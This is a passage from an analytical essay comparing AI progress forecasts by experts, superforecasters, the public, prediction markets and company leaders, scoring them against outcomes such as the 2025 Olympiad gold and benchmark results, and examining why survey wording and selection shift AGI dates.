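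Some respondents probably didn't answer the question as written, either. The scenarios took up more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One superforecaster admitted reading it as asking for a probability. The public's average for rapid progress was 26%, slightly above the experts', which was an exception to the usual pattern. But this doesn't show that the public thought rapid progress more likely than the experts did.

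Ezra Karger, who leads the project, defended asking panelists to predict the panel's answers. He argued that even a panelist determined to call progress rapid whatever happens could still make a useful prediction of what everyone else will say. titotal replied that a single answer can't separate what people believe about AI from what they believe about the panel, and suggested asking for both. That seems right. Asking for both would add only one question and keep a version that the institute can score.

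By early December the institute had corrected the report and the launch post, which now state that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was rapid. Karger maintained that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it didn't invalidate the rest of the report. The error affected one of 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole.

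Critics also objected to the slow scenario, which includes robots that can unload a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Panelists had no option for anything slower, so the 28% covers everything from that scenario down to no progress at all.

The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the main problem because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, not for the size of the vote. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but of the panel's opinion rather than of AGI itself. The two probabilities should be close if panelists trust each other's judgment. For example, a panelist who saw an 82% chance of AGI would answer 80% if they thought a majority would recognise AGI 95% of the time if it had arrived and wrongly announce it 10% of the time if it hadn't.

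The dates are less secure, because a majority could take years to accept that a system meets the definition. The institute also planned LEAP as a three-year project. Unless it continues for decades, there will be no panel to vote in 2050, and forecasters are unlikely to win a prize for getting that date right.

### Economists, industry staff and other experts

LEAP's first three waves showed little sign that economists are more skeptical of rapid AI progress than people in the AI industry, despite the two groups' reputations. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair among the four professions on each of the 68 forecasts with a clear direction. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference.

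Chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen may not mean much, because the same people answered all the questions and many of the forecasts cover the same subject at different dates. But most of the groups had only about 70 people, so moderate differences could easily have been missed. The institute's summary of wave 8 doesn't break down the AGI dates by profession.

Only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the group is also not a sample of people building the most advanced models. The leaders of such companies have given much earlier dates than the panel. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

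Experts disagree widely, but mostly with others in their own profession. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. To compare this kind of disagreement with each person's own uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

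Var(*X*) = mean(*σ*ᵢ²) + Var(*μ*ᵢ)

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average outcome that expert *i* expects, and *σ*ᵢ measures how uncertain that expert is. The first term is the uncertainty within a typical forecast, and the second is the disagreement between forecasters. Across the questions that allowed the calculation, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%.

LEAP normally produces ranges like the one for AGI, 2039 to 2065, by taking the median of the quartiles that individual experts give. Such ranges show how unsure a typical expert is but leave out most of the disagreement between experts. For the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030, the typical expert's middle range was 9% to 28%, while the middle range of the combined distribution was 7% to 35%. A combined range for AGI would presumably also be wider than 26 years.

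Among the public, individual uncertainty explained only 37% of the variance. Members of the public disagreed with one another more than the experts did, relative to the doubt people in each group expressed about their own forecasts.

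## Forecasts that have come due, scored by group

Three years before LEAP began, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked experts and superforecasters about AI. Some of the tournament's deadlines have passed, and events have already overtaken several of LEAP's forecasts. Nearly all the forecasts of AI's abilities were too low. Experts clearly beat superforecasters on AI in the tournament, but the difference between the groups is less clear in LEAP.

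### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised their answers in teams over four stages. The institute gave prizes for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. For questions that nobody can settle for decades, it rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say.

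One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests, much like those in the stronger Metaculus question but with the game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. Another asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Group | Advanced AI (90% range) | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
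|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 (2035–2120) | 1% | 20.5% | 75% |
| AI experts | 2046 (2029–2100) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only nine AI experts answered the question about advanced AI, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. Discussion reduced the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38%, but the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

Both groups were more cautious than Metaculus. In October 2022, Metaculus's medians were 2028 for the weaker AGI question and 2040 for the stronger one. Hadshar judges the tournament's criteria to be between the two in difficulty.

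Some of these long-range answers are hard to reconcile with what the same people said soon afterwards. Superforecasters had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, but in a follow-up survey they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI demandingly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or that changes the world as much as if it did. But answers within the follow-up also conflicted, since about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years and only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070.

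The tournament's short-range questions are a better test. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and four of these were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
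| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no forecast gives average Brier scores of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. The experts did better, but both groups did worse than someone who answered 50% every time, who would have scored 0.25.

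The experts' lead over the superforecasters on AI questions disappeared once the other subjects were included, partly because of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed fast enough for this to make their forecasts more accurate. Some of the AI experts' success may therefore come from a general tendency to expect progress in one's own field.

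Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

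### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold.

Shortly before the contest, traders on Manifold thought an AI gold medal slightly less likely than not. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%, and a smaller market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 44%. The smaller market had been at about 70% earlier in the year, according to one of its traders. Others then posted evidence that language models were bad at subtle reasoning, and one bet against gold after hearing an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao.

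Comparing Manifold's 45% with the superforecasters' 2.3% would be unfair, because the traders had seen almost three more years of progress. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes a list of median dates, apparently from Metaculus, that allows a better comparison. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 in July 2022, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. During the tournament, this group expected gold in about seven years. If the chance had been the same every year, that would mean a 26% chance within three years. The group's actual figure was probably lower, since forecasters would have expected AI to improve over time, but it could easily have been above the experts' 8.6%.

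Metaculus forecasters also predicted too late a date for an AI gold medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics, a similar contest for programmers. The final community forecast on qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022) was November 2025, but Metaculus resolved the question with a date in February 2025.

In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano said that if Yudkowsky won, he would earn "1 bit of epistemic credit". One bit is a factor of two, which is the ratio between their probabilities, so someone who had trusted both equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions. By the same measure, the tournament's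 experts earned 1.9 bits more than the superforecasters.

That is modest credit for one event, and the result was close. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. With one more hard problem in the set, both models would have missed gold. The superforecasters would then have looked better, but probably only for a year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

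### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of LEAP's early questions have deadlines at the end of 2026 or later, but AI has already exceeded several of the forecasts. The table combines figures from Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, with the institute's reports.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2026 | Below 32% for most panelists | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
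| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming), end of 2026 | Well below 23% on average in all three groups | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
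| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% for most panelists | 5.7% |

The limits in the first two rows are Todd's own forecasts. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but he didn't expect AI to score 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. AI came within three points of that score more than three years early.

The groups made nearly the same mistake on the time horizon. In May the record passed the public's forecast but was still 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. In October Todd thought his forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. If it comes true, the public's forecast will have been too low by one doubling and the other two groups' by about 0.8 of a doubling.

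Revenue has continued to grow since July. According to Todd, Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September, and Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. The total, $115 billion, is about a quarter more than the superforecasters predicted, a much smaller miss than the one on FrontierMath. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high.

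The forecasts for AI-assisted work are the closest to the outcome, and nothing so far rules out the longer-range ones for 2030. Experts forecast that 18% of work hours would be AI-assisted in 2030, which Murphy and colleagues describe as roughly four times the level when the forecast was made. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025. It would have to grow by 26% a year to reach 18% by the end of 2030, and by 12% a year to reach the public's forecast of 10%.

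### The Millennium Prize problems

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous math problems, of which people had solved one in 25 years. Experts gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and OpenAI published the computer-checked proof.

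The outcome is almost no help in judging which group forecasts better, because superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as experts. Individuals disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less.

Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later revealed to be Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities argued that AI based on existing patterns could not supply the new concepts such problems need, an argument that has proved wrong for at least one problem.

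Some sceptical panelists also pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award. They thought this made a deadline of 2027 or 2030 almost impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. Their low numbers partly reflected this rule, so it is a little harsh to score them as forecasts of AI's ability.

The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a problem of this kind, which looks much worse but doesn't give a probability for 2026. If a researcher thought the event equally likely in every year until it happened, that median would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. That is lower than the LEAP experts' 10%, though the LEAP forecast covered an extra year or so.

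Undated figures from the platforms were slightly higher than LEAP's. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a 26.5% chance before 2030, even though its question requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave 31% for 2025 to 2029. Only 17 people had forecast on the first and about 53 on the second, so these figures hardly represent either site.

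Todd, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027, names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one correct bold prediction is weak evidence of skill when so many prominent people make bold predictions.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

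The website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI's progress in 2025. The survey drew 421 respondents between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

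Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results for December 2025:

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
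| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of AI's abilities. The 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 is especially striking because Todd later forecast only 32% for the end of 2026, and even that was high for LEAP. But the accuracy of the 40% forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of about 24%, while the survey was open. People who answered before the announcement were roughly 30 points too low, and those who answered after were about 10 points too high. The median of the whole sample happened to fall almost exactly on the result.

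Respondents could also give ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so people had a fair idea of how uncertain they were. For revenue, only 58% did. The survey form gave an outdated starting figure, which explains some of the error. If respondents had been given Epoch's estimate of the true starting figure, about $6.4 billion, the more optimistic ones might have tripled it to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

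Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Epoch counted all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than guessing 50% each time. But in May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the weapons question because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question the score would be 0.14, so this group's result depends heavily on how it is settled.

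### Todd's ranking

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than there was, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

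He also checked *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. He reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. But it underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who make this mistake will underestimate future scores on any benchmark where current scores are low.

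Forecasts about the wider economy held up much better. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They deserve some credit, but the tournament's "nothing changes" rule would have produced the same forecast.

Open Philanthropy found a similar split in an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, the volume of research and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. AI companies' revenue no longer fits this pattern, since even the optimists in the AI Digest survey expected only about half of what the companies earned.

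### Testing the ranking

Todd's conclusion that most people expected too little progress is well supported. The ranking of the groups by accuracy is less certain, because it rests on few independent questions. On the four AI tests in the 2022 tournament, experts gave the actual outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were unrelated, multiplying these ratios would give a factor of 65 in the experts' favor. But better language models contributed to all four, and if the results were counted as one event, the factor would be only about 3.

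The same problem affects LEAP. If a group's errors on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions give as much information about its average error as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, six questions are worth 1.7 independent ones, and no number of questions is ever worth more than two. The true correlation may be lower or higher, but Epoch notes that models which do well on one of the AI Digest benchmarks tend to do well on the others.

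All of the recent forecasts also cover one period of unusually fast progress, when the group that gives the highest numbers tends to score best, whether it has insight or just forecasts high by habit. The same habit can produce poor scores when progress is slow, as the experts' results on climate technology show. A fair test of the groups would need some years in which AI progressed more slowly than people expected, and there haven't been any since LEAP began.

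Scoring forecasts before their deadlines adds another bias, because underestimates show up first. If a panelist predicted that AI would reach 30% by the end of 2026 and it reached 50% in March, Todd could count the forecast as too low in October. If another panelist predicted 99%, nobody could call that too high until the year was over. This bias can't explain errors as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes the record look more one-sided than it may turn out to be.

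The order was different on at least one question. Superforecasters gave the highest median for the 2026 time horizon, slightly above the experts, and also expected eight-hour tasks two years sooner. They made these forecasts in spring 2026, after raising their estimates of AI's impact by more than any other group. A ranking based on their 2022 or 2025 forecasts may no longer apply to them.

Todd is also scoring his own forecasts, since he sits on the panel. In March 2025 he published an argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so a finding that cautious forecasters were wrong suits his position. He is open about his failures, and anyone can check the benchmark scores. But he chose which forecasts to discuss, and that choice matters most when judging company leaders, who make many vague predictions and rarely attach probabilities.

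Even a perfect ranking of forecasters by their accuracy on benchmarks wouldn't show who is right about when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. Some people who expect AGI late also expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, but don't think the scores measure what matters. Epoch gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, as an example.

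Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, so he considered gold twice as likely if such AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. He would have changed his mind less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. Later successes in mathematics justify a further shift towards early dates, but they can't each double the odds, because they largely result from the same advance.

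### Groups without a fair score

The "public" in Todd's ranking is LEAP's public panel. No comparable score exists for people who answer ordinary polls, because nobody can score their predicted dates for AGI when the term is undefined. They may well have erred in the opposite direction from the panel, by expecting too much too soon.

AI researchers in the large surveys have a track record on individual tasks, but it can't go in the same table as LEAP's because they answered in different years and mostly gave dates, while LEAP's panelists gave probabilities and benchmark scores for fixed deadlines. The closest the two groups came to a shared question was on the Millennium Prize problems, but the wording differed.

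Traders and Metaculus forecasters can't be ranked against the panel either. They did comparatively well on the Olympiad, but that is only one event, and the groups made their forecasts on different dates. A fair comparison would require all three groups to answer the same question in the same week. Scoring company leaders fairly would require someone to list all their predictions, including the forgotten ones, before knowing how they turned out.

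## Why the three groups give different dates

In 2023, the median guess among Americans was that human-level AI would arrive in 2028, about twenty years earlier than AI researchers predicted that autumn. In 2026, the public expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years later than experts did. The people, the questions and the state of AI all differed between the two surveys, and any of these differences could explain why the public went from the earliest group to the latest.

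### Where the public is early and where it is late

The public also looks more sceptical than specialists in a survey separate from LEAP. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, received 1,026 responses from a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans and, if so, when. About 72% said it would never happen, and 13% expected it within ten years.

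| Who and when | What AI has to do | Public's date | AI experts' date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of The Conversation, 2017 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2039 | 2061 |
| US adults, 2018 | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | 2026 | 2061 (2016, stricter definition) |
| US adults, 2023 | "Human-level AI", with no definition | 2028 | 2047 (HLMI) |
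| Swedish adults, 2024 | All types of jobs, as well as humans | Never | 2116 (2023, stricter definition) |
| US panel (LEAP), 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks, 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 |

The public gives the earliest dates when the description of the AI is loose or sets a low standard, and the latest when it is concrete and demanding. Some of this reversal could come from when the surveys were done, because those with early public dates are older and experts' dates have moved earlier since 2018. But that can't be the main cause, because LEAP's experts still expected AGI only in 2050, more than twenty years after the date the public had given for undefined human-level AI.

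### What people take the words to mean

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults. In it, 59% of the public and 40% of the researchers thought AI more likely than not already had intelligence, defined as being "capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments". Someone who thinks so could reasonably say that AGI has already arrived.

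The public was more skeptical than researchers about AI's mental capacities. Only 25% of the public thought AI could already perceive and be aware of the world, compared with 41% of researchers. The public was also more likely to answer "never" for each of the eight mental capacities in the survey. For example, 52% said AI would never have emotions, twice the researchers' share.

This could explain the reversal. If many members of the public think AI is already intelligent and many others think it will never do certain things, their median depends heavily on which belief a question prompts. Asking about an undefined "AGI" encourages people to answer "already", and Sentience Institute then left out anyone who answered "never". Asking about every type of job encourages more doubtful answers. Researchers give fewer extreme answers, so the public's median can move from earlier than the researchers'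 to later.

That account fits the surveys but remains conjecture, because none of them randomly gave some respondents the bare term and others a demanding definition. The Swedish results offer some support, since more respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines (34%) than expected AI to do all types of jobs as well as humans (28%). At least some people must have found AI doing every job harder to imagine than superintelligence. Fors Connolly and colleagues think that asking about jobs may have made their respondents more sceptical, since it has a similar effect on AI researchers.

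The order of the questions may also affect the answers. Before mentioning any dates, the Swedish survey asked people whether the event would happen, and most said no. When Bryson Gillette put "never" at the end of a list of dates for expert-level AI, very few Americans chose it. The gap is very large, but the countries and definitions differ, so it only hints at an effect of question order.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

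The AIMS medians were two and five years, answers that people might type if they had no real forecast and simply meant "soon". The AIMS results can't distinguish such people from those who had thought about the question. But another part of the survey by Dreksler and colleagues shows what people do when they have little to go on. They asked some respondents to guess the median probability that researchers and the public would each give for AI having subjective experience by 2034. The true medians were 25% for researchers and 30% for the public. The researchers' median guess was 50% for both groups. The public's median guess was 50% for researchers and 40% for the public.

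Both groups apparently answer 50% when they don't know, so this habit, which may explain the public's early date in the 2018 survey, is not limited to laypeople.

The Swedish answers are another reason to doubt that people forecast each event separately. Respondents who gave an early date for AI doing all jobs also tended to give early dates for uncontrollable superintelligence (correlation 0.70), better living standards (0.57) and even medical breakthroughs (0.43). They may have had a consistent view of how fast AI is moving, or just kept ticking the same box. Either way, their date for human-level AI reflects a general attitude as well as any thoughts about that milestone.

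Careless answers can explain some of the early dates but not the reversal. A person who means "soon" would presumably have told LEAP the same, but the LEAP public's median forecast was eleven years away.

### Engaged panelists and knowledge of AI

LEAP's public panel came largely from people who had been highly engaged in earlier forecasting research. If such people are more careful, they might give later dates than ordinary poll respondents, which would partly explain the reversal.

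The Swedish survey counts against this, because its respondents came from a random sample of the population and were at least as sceptical. About three quarters of the people invited didn't reply, but those who did had no special history of forecasting. Murphy and colleagues also found no consistent difference within LEAP's public between people with good and bad forecasting records. Neither is a direct test, which would require asking a new sample LEAP's questions.

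Ignorance of recent progress is a more natural explanation for late dates. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of the educated public forecast far worse than experts or superforecasters, so LEAP's public may know less. Among the AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues, the median date for AI with subjective experience was 2043 for those who used generative AI more than once a day, 2050 for those who used it once a week, and 2055 for those who used it every few months, although the last group had only 19 people.

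The same survey found no significant effect of AI use on the dates the public gave. The Swedish results are similar. Among people who gave a date for AI doing all jobs, the correlation between that date and self-rated knowledge was 0.02, although Fors Connolly and colleagues had expected knowledge to affect timing. For superintelligence, the correlation was 0.14, with people who rated their knowledge higher giving slightly later dates. People are poor judges of their own knowledge, so actual knowledge could still affect the dates.

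In LEAP, the public and the experts roughly agreed about the end of 2026 and disagreed only about later years. This may be because people who haven't watched several years of rapid progress find it harder to believe that it will continue. A lack of facts about current AI can't easily explain why they disagreed only about later years.

### Is the wording or the group more important?

The table compares how much the forecast changes when the same group is asked a different question with how much it changes when a different group is asked the same question. Dates far in the future can differ by decades without a large difference in outlook, so the last column gives the ratio of the longer wait to the shorter one.

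| What changes | What stays the same | Difference in 50% date | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | AI researchers, 2023 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | AI researchers, 2023, HLMI | 17 years | 2.0 |
| Readers of The Conversation or AI experts | Wording of the 2017 survey | 22 years | 2.0 |
| Public or experts | LEAP's eight-hour tasks | 7 years | 2.8 |
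| Public or AI researchers | Question on AI with subjective experience, 2024 | None | 1.0 |

The wording has the largest effect by both measures. In years, its effect is more than three times as large as either gap between the public and experts on human abilities. The top two rows are also the best evidence in the table, because AI Impacts assigned those questions at random. In the other rows, the groups differ in many ways besides expertise.

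The gap between tasks and occupations is an extreme case, though. A more typical change of wording matters about as much as a change of group. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of paid tasks doubled the predicted wait, about the same effect as switching from readers to experts in 2017.

The last row of the table shows that the two groups can give the same date when they share a definition. Dreksler and colleagues defined subjective experience for both groups, and each gave a median of 2050 for the year when the chance of AI having it would reach 50%. However, researchers have no obvious advantage on that subject, so there was less reason to expect a gap. The public also gave a higher median chance that AI would never have subjective experience, 25% compared with 10% among researchers.

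Changing the question format didn't significantly affect the dates in this survey, although it shifted the dates for HLMI by 17 years. Format can't explain the public's reversal, because LEAP asked all its groups in the same way, and the 2018 survey of the public used the format that produces later dates among researchers.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions cause much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement. They note that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Better wording would make forecasts easier to compare, but they would still differ.

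### Who counts as an expert

In February 2026, 59 people working on AI safety and other existential risks answered a survey before a summit on those risks. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to estimate when this would be feasible rather than when it would be adopted.

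The safety leaders answered a question worded almost the same as the one that produced a date of 2116 from conference authors in 2023. The middle half of the safety leaders' answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. They all therefore expected most jobs to be automatable before 2047, the conference authors' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Some of the 83-year gap comes from differences between the surveys. The conference authors' date is an average of curves fitted to answers from two question formats. When researchers were asked directly when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 70 years, or about 2093. The safety leaders were also asked about a lower threshold, 90% of roles instead of all of them. If the last tenth of roles doubled the wait, as in the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the safety leaders' date would be 2040. With both adjustments,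 the groups would still be more than fifty years apart.

Two years of progress might account for much of the rest, because the conference authors' date for full automation had moved by 48 years between their previous two surveys. A comparison with LEAP avoids that problem, because its experts answered only two or three months after the safety leaders. The experts gave 2050 for an AGI that needed no physical skills, assuming that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it existed. The safety leaders' date was 17 years earlier, even though their AGI also had to do most physical jobs. Several safety leaders commented that robots made their dates later, and one put the delay at one to three years.

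Selection is the obvious explanation. People who think AGI is a century away have less reason to spend their careers on its dangers and are less likely to be invited to such a summit. The published results also cover only those who agreed to share their answers. But people who study the question for years may also come to expect AGI sooner because the evidence supports an earlier date. One survey of people already in the field can't separate the two explanations.

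The respondents read many of the same arguments and know one another, so their 59 similar dates are much weaker evidence than 59 independent ones would be. The narrow range of their answers therefore doesn't show how reliable those answers are.

Selection has smaller effects among other experts. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at an AGI conference gave 2040, people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave 2048, and members of the Greek AI society gave 2050. The AGI group also had the highest response rate. Walsh notes that 64% of them responded, compared with 31% of everyone invited, which pulled the combined date earlier.

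Even people with similar credentials can give dates decades apart. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that in the 2016 survey of AI researchers, Asian respondents expected HLMI more than 30 years sooner than North Americans. That gap is larger than the one between the public and experts in 2017. Differences in knowledge seem unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the survey can't show what caused it.

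Superforecasters who are more interested in AI also seem to expect AGI sooner. 80,000 Hours compares superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, with Samotsvety, a group whose members follow AI closely. In 2023 Samotsvety gave about a 28% chance by 2030, on what 80,000 Hours treats as the same definition. But ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety had given later dates in 2022, so its interest in AI probably explains only part of the difference.

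Some people outside AI safety also give early dates. Respondents to a survey about AI and national security gave a median best guess of 2032 for AGI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. They may have meant something different by AGI, but a third of them expected AI to escape human control permanently within ten years, so they too expected AI to have dramatic effects.

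Company leaders are an even more selected group. In early 2025 they were predicting AGI in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later, Sarma and colleagues wrote that some expected it within one to four years. Company leaders see new models before anyone else, but they also need investors to believe in rapid progress.

### Counting and averaging the answers

A few very late answers can move a group's mean by decades. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the AGI conference group's median for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but its mean was 2073. The safety leaders gave no such answers, so their mean, 2034, was only a year later than their median.

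This effect is certain because it follows from arithmetic. But it explains little of the gap between the public and experts, since almost none of the headline dates are simple averages of years.

How pollsters treat "never" answers matters more. The Swedish public's median answer on when AI would do all jobs was "never". Excluding everyone who gave that answer, as Sentience Institute did with its AGI question, lowers the median to 11 to 15 years, or roughly 2035 to 2039. The public would then appear to expect full automation about eighty years earlier than AI researchers do, whereas with the "never" answers included, the public is more sceptical than the researchers.

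Only 5% of respondents in the Swedish study said AGI was more than 20 years away. They made up about a fifth of those who gave a date, but the study's abstract gives the impression that the public in general expects AGI that late.

### How quickly each source changes

A Metaculus forecast can change within hours, whereas the latest published medians from AI Impacts are from 2023. Comparing the two today makes AI researchers look more cautious than they may now be. In 2022, though, both sources were recent, and the forecast was 2040 on the stronger Metaculus question and 2060 for HLMI among AI researchers. The definitions differed, but old data can't explain the twenty-year gap.

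Newer surveys of experts do not always give earlier dates. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys, the first from 1972, and found that the dates had moved later since 2016. AI researchers' forecasts did not move much earlier until 2023.
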